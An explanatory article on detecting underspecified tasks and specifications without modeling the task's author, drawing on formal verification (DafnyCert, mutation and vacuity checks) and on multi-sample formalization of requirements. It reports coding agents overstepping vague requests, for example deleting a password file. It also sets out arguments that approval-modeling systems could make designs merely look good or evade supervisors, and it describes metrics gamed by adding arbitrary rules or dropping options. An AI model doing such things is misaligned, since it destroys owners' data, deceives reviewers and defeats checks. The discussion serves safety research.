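# Flagging underspecified tasks without modeling the person who wrote them

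## What does it mean to flag a gap in a task without modeling its author?

A task is underspecified when more than one result would satisfy it as worded. Most instructions in ordinary language are underspecified. For example, someone who asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools) to free some space on a disk rarely lists the files that must be kept. The agent usually decides which files to keep by estimating what the person had in mind. It can instead examine only the task and the state of the world, notice that the wording allows more than one result, and report this without modeling the person who wrote the task.

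Developers today mostly rely on an estimate of the user's intent. In the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document's defaults as a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference, and says more autonomous systems will need skills that include tracking a user's intent over time.

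The guesses go wrong often enough to measure. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a scenario in which they gave four coding agents the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were trash, two belonged to a project, and the fifth held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the password file. Across the benchmark's 500 scenarios, the rate of such overreach ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent and its underlying model. Missing information caused much of the overreach. On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed the list.

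Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which tested agents on maintaining software systems and varied how clearly each instruction named the action, its target and its scope. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or went further than the job required.

### The proposal to do without human models

The idea of leaving the person out comes from a wider argument about safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, urged researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work well without any representation of what people want. Their argument starts from the specification problem, which is how to specify desired behaviour, and only desired behaviour,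 in a complex domain. Much safety research tackles this problem indirectly, by having the system learn a model of the goal from what people state, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call all such models human models, and they also use the term for models that imitate human thinking for other purposes.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose a very capable AI system designs the mass transit for a new city. The engineers first try it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think how much this should reassure the engineers depends on what the system knows. A system with a model of human approval can earn approval by making the design good or by making it look good, and the second may be easier. A system that knows a great deal about traffic and nothing about reviewers could make a bad design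 look good only by accident. So a design that looks good is more likely to be good when the system's knowledge is about transit and not about the people who will inspect it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

They grant that removing the human model does not eliminate the problem. Engineers who reject odd-looking designs and adjust the system until it stops producing them are also selecting for designs that fool them. But that selection happens over only a few rounds of debugging, while a system with a model of approval can select for approval throughout its search.

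The other main reason to avoid modeling people is manipulation. A good psychological model of people makes it much easier to hide activity from a supervisor or find a loophole the supervisor will overlook. A system without one would be bad at such things even if a bug had left it with the wrong goal. Kumar and Garrabrant add some more speculative dangers, such as that a detailed enough simulation of a person could itself suffer. They do not present the case as decisive.

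The argument about audits concerns superhuman planners, but it also applies to small gaps in small tasks. If an agent frees disk space by predicting which deletions the owner will accept, it will lean toward files whose loss the owner won't notice. A folder that nobody has opened for two years is a good candidate, but it may hold something the owner cannot replace. The owner sees free space and nothing obviously missing, and approves. That approval is poor evidence that the agent chose well, because the agent chose deletions it expected the owner to approve.

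Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their approach requires a person, or a system that does not model people, to turn each useful goal into a well-specified task that does not depend on facts about people. Explicit specifications are fragile because the people who write them usually leave out things they care about. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modeling people.

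A system that flags gaps is a modest response to that difficulty. A person still writes the specification, and the system looks for places where several answers would satisfy it, so that the person can decide between them. If the system can find these gaps without knowing what people want, only people need that knowledge.

### What counts as a gap

A specification is a statement of what counts as doing the task, in a formal language or in ordinary words. Programmers have an exact version. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, write a specification as a pair (P, Q). P, the precondition, picks out the inputs that the program has to handle. Q, the postcondition, is a test that takes an input and an output and comes out true or false. For an input x, the admissible outputs are all those that pass the test:

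A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) is true }

A specification is strong if every allowed input has exactly one admissible output, and weak if some allowed input has more than one. For example, the postcondition of a program that sorts lists of numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. Given the list [3, 1, 2], the program could then return [1, 2, 3] or [5, 6], so the specification is weak. If the programmer also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, only [1, 2, 3] is admissible. Every other list also has exactly one admissible output, so the specification is now strong.

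Applying this definition requires only counting outputs, without considering what the author wanted. That makes it attractive, but it also means that counting can find questions the author left open and not those the author answered wrongly. For example, a specification that demands descending order is just as strong as one that demands ascending order, but it is useless to a programmer who wanted ascending. Silva and colleagues point out that even a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification does not establish that the specification captures what the programmer intended.

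Here, a task is underspecified if a single reading of it allows more than one answer, and ambiguous if its text has more than one reading. "Half of six plus four" is ambiguous because it can mean seven or five, but it isn't underspecified, because each reading gives only one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says they will visit "one of my sisters". The meaning is clear, but the listener doesn't know which city the speaker will visit.

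A request can be both ambiguous and underspecified, and the two faults are easy to confuse. In a request to reduce disk utilization, "disk utilization" can mean the share of space that files occupy or the share of time that the disk is busy. Settling on space removes the ambiguity but doesn't establish which files may be deleted.

Researchers who study AI agents draw these distinctions differently. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) call a request underspecified when its words and context do not determine the user's intended sequence of actions. They are right to include context, because the same words can determine the answer on one disk but not on another. But their definition depends on the user's intention, while counting admissible outputs does not. The practical conclusion is much the same. They hold that an agent that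 picks one interpretation and acts on it has made an assumption about the user, and that it should ask or hold off when necessary.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, uses "underspecification" more narrowly, only for requests that an agent cannot carry out until it obtains some missing information. A request to free disk space would not qualify, since an agent can carry it out in many ways.

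That exclusion matters because the gap is hardest to see in the tasks an agent can finish despite it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks, made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or missing, and ran five language models on them in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools). Unclear goals lowered the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, so a person would notice that something had gone wrong. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, and in most of these runs the finished work gave no sign of trouble, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the original constraints, including those the agent never saw, and supplied tools that would violate them. The drop therefore measures how seldom agents keep to a restriction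 by luck or good judgement when the task leaves it vague or omits it, rather than how often they disobey.

### Two readings of "without modeling the author"

For the purpose of finding gaps, a human model is any part of a system that represents or predicts what people want, think or approve of. One use of such a model is intent inference, in which the system fills a gap by estimating what the author meant and carries on as if the author had written it. A system can contain a human model without using it this way, so "without modeling the author" can mean either that the system doesn't infer intent (the weak reading) or that it contains no human model at all (the strict reading).

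The weak reading forbids inference about this particular author while the system runs the task. It still allows the use of a large language model trained on human writing, which might translate "get the disk below 90%" into a formula, provided that no step estimates what the person would prefer. A rough check is to submit the same words and files under another name, with a different history of past conversations, and see whether the system flags the same gaps. If the flags change, something in the system is responding to the author. The check detects only guesses about the individual, so a system that always guesses what an average user would want will still pass.

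The strict reading also forbids components trained on human data. Kumar and Garrabrant lean this way, suggesting that an AI trained in a procedurally generated environment, a virtual world that an algorithm builds, seems significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. This reading rules out every agent in the experiments above, because each is built on a language model. It still allows older tools such as logic solvers, program verifiers and planning algorithms, but these need a formal specification, which a person would have to write because a language model may not.

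How much of the safety argument still holds depends on the reading. The worry about manipulation concerns how much information a system has about people, and a language model has just as much when it makes no guesses about one user. Only the strict reading helps there. The worry about audits concerns the system's objective, and here the weak reading helps somewhat, because a procedure that counts admissible outputs gives the same number whether or not anyone will like it. But if a language model wrote the formula, its model of what looks right to people has already shaped what the procedure counts. The weak reading provides less of the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, but it covers tasks in ordinary language, which is how most people give them.

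### A disk that is 96% full

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot ordered to bring disk utilization below 90%. It succeeds, but an inspection reveals that it deleted irreplaceable documents without first backing them up to tape. "Not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good," Weld and Etzioni wrote. They then devised constraints on what such a robot may disturb.

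Suppose a 100 GB disk holds 96 GB. To bring it below 90% full, the system must free more than 6 GB. Four actions are possible. The logs are records that programs keep of their own activity, and the cache stores copies of data to make programs faster.

| Action | Space freed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete thesis drafts that have no backup | 7 GB | No |
| Compress the logs | 7 GB | Yes |
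| Delete a cache | 4 GB | Yes, by rebuilding it |
| Delete program files | 5 GB | Yes, by rebuilding them |

The system can perform or skip each action, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In the notation above, the input x is the current state of the disk, an output y is one of the 16 combinations, and the postcondition Q is true when 96 minus the space freed is less than 90. Deleting the drafts or compressing the logs is enough alone, and 12 of the 16 combinations include at least one of these two actions. Of the other four, three fail: doing nothing, deleting only the cache, and deleting only the program files. The fourth deletes both the cache and the program files, which frees 9 GB and meets the goal. So A(x) has 13 members.

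Eight of the 13 plans destroy the thesis drafts, so a program that picked one at random would destroy them about 62% of the time. Choosing the plan with the fewest actions wouldn't help, because deleting the drafts and compressing the logs each take one step and leave exactly 89 GB on the disk. Both meet the stated goal equally well.

Most people would guess that the drafts should stay, and a current language model would usually guess the same, though not always, as the deleted passwords show. The guess also rests on a belief about the owner that may be wrong. The thesis may be one that its author abandoned years ago, and the logs may be evidence in a lawsuit, which nobody is allowed to alter. The system can establish from the disk alone that the drafts have no backup and that the other three actions are reversible, but not what the drafts are worth to their owner.

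A system that is not allowed to guess that fact can respond in four ways. It can test the task by looking for a witness, a case where two solutions both satisfy the specification but differ. Here, one plan deletes the drafts and another compresses the logs, which shows that the answer is open. It can offer the owner several solutions to choose from, perhaps the three plans from which no action could be dropped: the drafts alone, the logs alone, and the cache together with the program files. It can apply a conservative default, a fixed rule for things that the task does not mention. The simplest such rule, to leave them all unchanged, would block all 13 plans, so the system would need a subtler one, such as a ban on irreversible changes. Or it can ask for the missing information, which here might be only whether the drafts may be deleted.

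## How can a formal specification be tested for leaving the answer open?

The gap in the disk request was easy to find because there were only 16 combinations of actions to compare. Most programs accept too many inputs to check one by one. A sorting program, for example, accepts infinitely many lists. To find out whether its specification leaves the answer open, a tool must either prove that the specification settles the answer for every list or find one list for which it doesn't.

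Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to try both. It works on methods (named blocks of code that take inputs and return outputs) in Dafny, a language in which programmers write the specification beside the code. Dafny's verifier uses an automatic theorem prover to check that a method meets its specification on every allowed input.

### Four verdicts

Silva and colleagues define four verdicts by counting the admissible outputs A(x) for each input x that the precondition P allows. The table illustrates the verdicts with the 100 GB disk that holds 96 GB. In the first three rows, the only allowed input is that disk in its current state.

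| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | P allows at least one input, and every allowed input has exactly one admissible output | Compress the logs and change nothing else |
| Weak | Some allowed input has more than one admissible output | Bring the disk below 90% full |
| Infeasible | Some allowed input has no admissible output | Bring the disk below 70% full |
| Vacuous | P allows no input | If the disk holds more than 100 GB, delete the cache |

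The third request is infeasible because all four available actions together free only 23 GB, which leaves the disk 73% full. The fourth is vacuous because a 100 GB disk never holds more than 100 GB, so the rule never applies and every program satisfies it. A specification can be both weak and infeasible if one allowed input has two admissible outputs and another has none.

### What ordinary verification misses

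A verifier doesn't flag a weak specification. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SpecRL* by treating a program as the set of input-output pairs it can produce, and a specification as the set of pairs it allows. Verification establishes that the specification allows every pair the program can produce, but not that it allows only those pairs. For example, a postcondition of "true" accepts every output, so any program that runs to completion can verify against it.

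A less extreme example is a method that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. Its postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. Given [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the method returns 5 and passes verification. A method that returned 100 would also pass, because the postcondition doesn't require the result to come from the list.

### Proving that there is only one answer

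To rule out such cases, DafnyCert takes an arbitrary allowed input x and supposes that two outputs, y₁ and y₂, both pass the postcondition. If the prover can show that y₁ and y₂ must be equal whatever x is, then no input has two admissible outputs:

for every allowed x and all y₁, y₂: if Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), a collection of programming problems with formal specifications, gives an example of a specification that fails this kind of test. A method returns the larger of two integers a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 3 and b = 5, the results 3, 4 and 5 all pass. Also requiring the result to be at least b rules out 3 and 4, but 5, 6 and every larger number still pass.

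Suppose the programmer also requires the result to equal either a or b. Two passing results could then differ only if one is a and the other is b. But each result must be at least as large as both a and b, so a and b would have to be equal. No two passing results can differ, so the specification is strong.

DafnyCert carries out this argument by writing a short extra method that calls the original twice on the same input and asserts that the results agree. When Dafny checks a call, it uses only the called method's specification, not its code, so it has to prove the agreement from Q alone. That proof can fail even though a program without randomness always returns the same result for the same input.

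Zeng and colleagues had already built a version of this check that makes one call and compares the result with an arbitrary value assumed to satisfy the postcondition. Some proofs fail with this version because they need facts that Dafny has for returned values but not for arbitrary ones, such as that memory has already been allocated for them. Silva and colleagues used two real calls and supported more of the language, and they proved 515 specifications strong, compared with 453 for the older check.

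The proof shows that each allowed input has at most one admissible output. If the original method also verifies, it returns an admissible output for every allowed input, so the specification isn't infeasible. To catch vacuous specifications, DafnyCert adds a plainly false statement and uses Dafny to try to prove it. If Dafny succeeds, the assumptions contradict one another, so P allows no input. Dafny can fail to find a contradiction, so this check may not catch every vacuous specification.

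### Showing that there are two

If the proof fails, the specification may still be strong. One method in the dataset adds each number in a sequence to its neighbour. Its specification fixes the length of the result and the value of every element, so only one result is possible. But Dafny couldn't complete the proof until someone added a few lines of hints, because it doesn't automatically prove that two sequences with the same elements are equal.

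DafnyCert certifies a specification as weak only when it has a witness, which consists of a second program that also verifies, together with an allowed input on which the two programs return different results.

AddMinimumRungs, a method from VeriEquivBench, takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can manage, and computes how many rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, but VeriEquivBench had labelled the specification strong. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with "return 0", and the new version verified. It then ran both versions on a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a longest step of 1. The original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

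To find such a pair, DafnyCert makes small edits to the original program, such as changing a comparison or swapping two elements of a list, and keeps the edited versions that still verify. It aims to run each of these on 200 allowed inputs and compares the results with the original's. Random inputs seldom satisfy a demanding precondition, such as that the ladder's rungs be in strictly ascending order, so the tool reads the precondition and builds inputs that fit it. Without this step, 346 of the methods would have had no usable input.

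Many weak specifications accept a program that does no work and just returns a default value such as zero. In a sample of 491 methods, a search using every available edit found witnesses for 404. The crudest edit, replacing the whole program with one that returns a default value, was the most productive and was enough for 73% of those 404.

The evidence for a verdict can come from an untrusted source, because Dafny can recheck every verdict and a separate validator confirms that nobody has altered the method or its specification. When the automatic search left 340 methods undecided, Silva and colleagues settled four by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, a language model. The agent produced evidence that the validator accepted for all 336, at about 27 cents per method.

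This division of labour suits a system meant to find gaps without modeling anyone. What a language model has learned about people may influence which witness it proposes, but it can't create a gap in the specification or hide one that a proof or a witness has established.

### How often people and models misjudge a specification

Silva and colleagues tested DafnyCert on 3,910 methods, most from VeriEquivBench and the rest from an older collection called Dafny-Synthesis. It certified 3,570 (91.3%) automatically. Once the remaining cases were settled, there were 587 strong specifications and 3,323 weak ones. This high share doesn't show how common weak specifications are in software generally, because VeriEquivBench deliberately accepted incomplete specifications to get programs that verify.

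Both collections already classified their specifications as strong or weak, and the certified verdicts contradicted 638 of these labels (16.3%). Among the VeriEquivBench files that contain a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. A language model had written one version meant to be strong and another meant to be weak, and those labels record only which step produced each specification. In a sample of ten cases where a specification labelled weak was strong, five of the versions meant to be strong had no postcondition.

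Human annotators did better but still missed many gaps. In Dafny-Synthesis, where people had judged each specification individually, 20 of 218 labels were wrong according to the certified verdicts. In 19 of these, the annotators had called a weak specification strong, so they missed more than a third of the collection's 51 weak specifications.

The annotators judged whether the specification captured the task as described in English, which is a slightly different question. Some tasks deliberately allow more than one answer, and a faithful specification of such a task is weak. But when a task has one right answer, a specification that accepts two different answers can't have captured it. DafnyCert found gaps that careful readers had missed, without using the English description.

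### Distinguishing inputs, vacuity and mutation

The idea of exposing a gap with a second program and an input predates DafnyCert. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used it in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010) to construct programs from examples. One application was malicious software whose developers had scrambled the code to hide what it did. An analyst could run the program and record its outputs, but had no usable specification.

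*Sciduction* (2012) describes the procedure. A solver uses a fixed library of components to build a program that agrees with all the examples so far. It then looks for a second program that also agrees with them, and for an input on which the two programs differ, called a distinguishing input. The scrambled program supplies the correct output for that input, which eliminates at least one of the two candidates. This repeats until the solver can find no such second program.

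Suppose the library contains three operations, doubling, squaring and adding two, and the only example turns 2 into 4. All three fit the example. Testing the input 3 distinguishes them, because they turn it into 6, 9 and 5 respectively. If the correct output is 9, only squaring still fits and the procedure stops.

The procedure may have stopped too early. A program that multiplies by five and subtracts six also turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9, but the library can't express it. *Sciduction* states that the procedure is certain to find the right program only if the library can express it, and that otherwise it may return a wrong program that fits every example. DafnyCert has a similar weakness, because it looks for second programs only among a limited set of edits. The consequences are milder because DafnyCert requires a separate proof, not just a failed search, to certify a specification as strong.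 Without a proof or a witness, it gives only an estimate based on the share of edited programs that failed to verify.

Engineers who verify hardware met a related problem in the 1990s. They use model checking, which tests whether a model of a system satisfies a stated property in all its possible behaviour. A typical property is that a grant eventually follows every request. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out that a system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies this property vacuously. A vacuity check finds such cases by altering part of the property and running the verification again. If the property still holds after an engineer replaces "a grant follows" with something absurd, the part about grants did not affect the original result.

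This use of "vacuous" is broader than Silva's. In DafnyCert the word means that the precondition excludes every input, whereas in model checking a sensible property may hold trivially in one particular system. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues, who reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

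One way to find idle requirements is to alter the specification. Another is to alter the program and check whether it still satisfies the specification. Programmers have long tested their test suites this way, by planting small faults called mutants and counting how many the tests catch. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied the method to specifications in *MutDafny*, and DafnyCert uses their tool to make its edits. They assembled 40 kinds of edit, 30 from tools for other languages and ten from corrections that Dafny programmers had made to their own code.

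The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and 30,459 of them still verified. A surviving mutant only hints at a weak specification, because the edit may not have changed what the program does. Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours examining 284 survivors by hand. They found that 157 behaved exactly like the original, 77 revealed a real weakness, and 50 remained unclear. The 77 came from just five specifications. One was for a method that returns the elements two lists have in common. Its postcondition required every returned element to be in both lists but didn't require the method to return all such elements, so an empty list always passed.

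DafnyCert removes most of this manual work with an extra step that runs the original program and the mutant on the same inputs. It counts a mutant only if the results differ on an allowed input, which excludes mutants that behave like the original.

All these tests start with something to run or verify, but a person giving an AI system a task usually has no program yet. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) adapts the vacuity check to a list of requirements with no accompanying system, by checking whether some requirements make others redundant. DafnyCert's strength proof also relies on the specification alone. DafnyCert needs a working program only to show that the task is possible and to have something to mutate.

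### A gap in a verified system

Weak specifications occur in serious engineering as well as in exercises like the ladder and the lists. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues) presented a method for building practical distributed systems, which run across several computers, and proving them correct. One of its systems is a library that keeps copies of a service on several servers so that the service keeps running if one fails.

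Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, and a client that gets no reply may resend its request. If the request is to add one to a counter, a server that carries out both copies will add two. The IronFleet library contained code that recognised duplicates and ignored them, but its specification did not require this.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, showed the gap in a library's specification by changing seven lines of the library's code to switch off its handling of duplicates. The altered library still passed verification. They also combined the library's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that together the two specifications allowed the counter to be in any state after a single operation.

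In DafnyCert's terms, the altered library is a second program that verifies, and a duplicated request is an input on which the two programs differ. Fonseca and colleagues called this a bug, since programmers who use such a library generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the service running on top of the library could handle duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code noting the omission. The two groups agreed on what the specification allowed but not on whether it should have allowed it. Testing could not have settled that disagreement, but the test showed it to anyone who might rely on the library.

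The case also shows that a gap can be hard to find. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code at random and ran it on three functions where they knew the problem could appear. On average, it needed 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. The edits had to match in two separate layers of the code before the altered version would verify, so a search that makes one small edit at a time would probably have missed the gap.

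### The test on the disk

For the full disk, the test is simple enough to write out. Let d, l, c and p stand for deleting the drafts, compressing the logs, deleting the cache and deleting the program files. Each is 1 if the plan includes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The postcondition is:

7d + 7l + 4c + 5p > 6

The specification is strong only if any two plans that satisfy this inequality are identical. The earlier witness shows that it isn't strong, because deleting only the drafts and compressing only the logs both give 7, which satisfies the inequality. A solver would find this pair immediately, given only the size of each item and the available actions.

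Suppose the owner forbids irreversible actions. That sets d to 0 and leaves five plans. Four compress the logs and delete the cache, the program files, both, or neither. The fifth deletes the cache and the program files without compressing the logs. The request is still weak. If the owner also asks for the fewest actions, only compressing the logs remains, and the request is strong.

The wording is strong for this disk, but if the precondition covers every computer in a company, it could leave the answer open on a machine with two 7 GB sets of logs, where compressing either set would do. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to clean one disk once, but someone who wants an agent to clean every disk each week needs the test to cover all of them. That requires a proof, since the agent will meet disks that nobody has listed.

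### Where the test fails

DafnyCert assumes that programs are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and it excludes programs that use randomness. Without this assumption, a single program could produce two different results, so a difference between results wouldn't be evidence of a second program. The restriction would be awkward for an AI agent, which may free disk space one way today and another way tomorrow. Admissible outputs can still be counted for the agent's task, because the count depends on the specification, not the agent. But running the agent twice and comparing results can't replace that count, since the agent may choose the same plan both times even though twelve others would have passed.

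Provers are also incomplete. Dafny failed to prove 72 of the 587 strong specifications without help. It usually stopped within seconds, so Silva and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped. The proofs typically needed about 30 lines of new intermediate results. The search missed 268 of the weak specifications, often because it found no input that satisfied the precondition. A practical tool therefore needs a fifth response, "undecided", which a cautious system would also report to the author.

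Testing small programs takes a moderate amount of computing time. The median time was 2.6 seconds to prove a specification strong and 35 seconds to find a witness, and the whole dataset needed 58 hours of processing. But these programs were self-contained exercises, and the dataset left out 2,612 methods that Dafny couldn't verify. Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder.

A more powerful prover would help with all of that, but not with a specification that allows only one, wrong answer. In one example from Dafny-Synthesis, the annotators had labelled a specification weak because it didn't match the task, and DafnyCert certified it as strong. Silva and colleagues inspected it and found that both judgements were right, because the specification determined a single behaviour that differed from the one the task described.

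It is also easy to make a specification strong without learning anything about the task, for example by adding a rule that the program must choose the alphabetically first plan when several qualify. The disk request then has one admissible plan and passes the test, though the owner has not decided anything about the drafts. An AI system rewarded for producing strong specifications could close every gap this way. The test is informative only if the system runs it on what the author wrote, before anyone adds rules to fill the gaps.

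## Can the test be run on a task written in ordinary language?

The owner of the full disk asked in ordinary language for disk utilization below 90%, but a solver needs an inequality to test. Before any of the tests above can run, the request has to be translated into a formalization, a version in logic or code that a machine can check. Today a language model usually does this translation.

The solver can't detect a wrong translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) illustrates this with a formula that has "less than" where it should have "greater than". Both the right formula and the wrong one can be satisfied, so the solver correctly returns the same verdict for each.

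A translator can also choose between legitimate readings without reporting that it had a choice. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Language models often answer only one reading. A database query for either reading returns exactly one list of films, so a tool that counts admissible outputs would pass the query even though the request was ambiguous.

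Translating a task into a formal specification can also make it underspecified when the original text is not. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a language model formalize one task 30 times. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return -1 if there is none, so every list has one right answer. Only five of the 30 formalizations were correct. The most common one, produced eight times, accepted -1 even for lists that do contain such a position.

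### Translating the same sentence several times

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, present VERIMED, a system that checks for ambiguity before relying on any formal translation. A language model formalizes the same requirement several times in separate calls, at a setting that makes its output more varied. If the text allows more than one reading, the formalizations may differ.

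Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, so VERIMED compares them with a solver. Let A and B be two formalizations, and let C stand for background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. The solver searches for a state of the machine that satisfies the first line below, and then for one that satisfies the second:

C and A and not B

C and B and not A

The solver looks for a disputed state, which one formalization allows and the other forbids. If no such state exists, the two formalizations agree everywhere.

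Hall and Eiers illustrate this with a requirement for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body. The temperature T of the dialysis fluid must be within 33 to 40 °C. Their example has three different formalizations:

| Formalization | Is 33 °C allowed? | Is 40 °C allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 33 < T < 40 | No | No |
| 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 33 < T ≤ 40 | No | Yes |

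The first and second formalizations disagree at 33 and 40, the first and third only at 40, and the second and third only at 33. The solver has to search in both directions. The second formalization allows every temperature that the first allows, so a search for a state that satisfies the first and violates the second finds nothing. A search for a state that satisfies the second and violates the first finds 33 or 40.

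A disputed state is easy to act on because an engineer can say whether the fluid may be at exactly 33 °C without having to read a logical formula.

This test checks for ambiguity, so it doesn't replace the test for underspecification. Even if every sampled translation includes both ends of the range, the requirement still allows infinitely many temperatures. A system would therefore compare translations first, then count the outputs each reading allows.

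Some ambiguities make no difference in practice. Suppose the owner had asked to get the disk "down to 90%", which could mean below 90% or at most 90%. The two readings differ only on plans that free exactly 6 GB. No combination of 7, 7, 4 and 5 GB adds up to 6 GB, so the same 13 plans satisfy both readings. A solver given the disk's contents would find no disputed state, and the system wouldn't need to ask the owner to clarify.

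### Sixty-four requirements for a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers tested VERIMED on 64 safety requirements from a published case study of a hemodialysis machine. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalized each requirement five times. Every prompt included the same list of 85 variables, such as whether an alarm is on, so that the solver could compare the results.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%) because their formalizations differed. Two of these set the limit for detecting air in the blood at 0.2 mL for a flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The sampled formalizations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. This is a real fault in the text, because if both ranges include 200, the limit at that flow must be both 0.2 and 0.3 mL.

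VERIMED then gave the model the evidence of disagreement and prompted it to rewrite each flagged requirement until repeated formalizations matched. Afterward, all five samples agreed for every requirement.

That result shows that the new wording is clear to the model, but not that the model chose the right reading. For the air detector, the new text puts a flow of exactly 200 in the lower range, which gives it the stricter limit. That may be sensible, but it is a decision about a medical device that the original text didn't make. For the temperature, the model added the word "inclusive". Another requirement supports that choice at the 33 °C limit only, because it calls for an alarm when the temperature falls below 33 °C, which suggests that 33 itself is acceptable.

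One rewrite clearly changed the requirement. The original had a pump deliver an anticoagulant, a drug that stops blood from clotting, "at the set rate or set volume". The new version drops volume and has the pump deliver the drug at exactly the set rate. A machine that doses by volume would meet the original requirement but not the new one. Dropping an option is an easy way to make samples agree, so it improves the test result even though it changes the task. Adding an arbitrary rule can make a weak specification strong in the same way.

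VERIMED shows the final text to a user for review, but a user who sees only a precise sentence may not notice what was lost. Showing the disputed state would be more useful. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a system that samples several formalizations in a similar way and then asks the user a question. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a version of the solver-based check. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models translate a text separately, and a score records how many agree. When too few agree, the product returns up to two competing readings, with scenarios that show how they differ.

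Hall and Eiers had no human judgements of which requirements were ambiguous. The 12 flags therefore measure how often one model's translations varied. Some flags may be due to translation errors, and some of the other 52 requirements may be ambiguous in ways that didn't appear in the samples.

The list of variables can hide ambiguity too. If the list for the disk contains a variable for the share of space in use but none for the share of time the disk is busy, no sample can take "utilization" in the second sense, so all five would agree. A careless list can also make a clear task look ambiguous. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* warns that translations often disagree because two variables overlap or a description is vague, so that "2 years" of service becomes 2 in one translation and 24 months in another.

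### How much disagreement comes from the text?

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) measured how often separate agents agree when they formalize the same text, using 96 sets of clinical trial eligibility criteria, such as limits on age or weight. One agent turned the criteria into a formal condition in Dafny. A second agent, which did not see the first one's thresholds, read the same text and wrote a program to decide who is eligible. Dafny then checked the program against the condition.

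In an earlier version of the experiment, both agents received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, which left them almost nothing to disagree about. The check succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each agent had to read the text itself, agreement fell to 59.3%, even with the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, in both roles. The newest pair of models Maji tested, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on only 34.4% and contradicted each other on 42.7%. In the rest, one agent included criteria that the other missed.

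The agents agreed less often on longer documents. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, they agreed on 78.6% of documents from which the first agent extracted one to three numerical limits, but on only two of the 13 documents with eight or more. Translations of a long task for an AI agent would probably differ somewhere almost every time, so a system should compare them clause by clause.

Ambiguity explains only part of the disagreement. In one trial, one agent required an age above 18 and the other an age of at least 18, which could come from loose wording. In another, one required an age of at least 18 and the other an age below 18. One sentence is unlikely to fairly support both, and Maji lists reversed exclusion criteria among the recurring errors. Maji also told the first agent to read literally and the second to reason about what the trial's designers intended, including limits that the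 text only implied. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from this difference in instructions.

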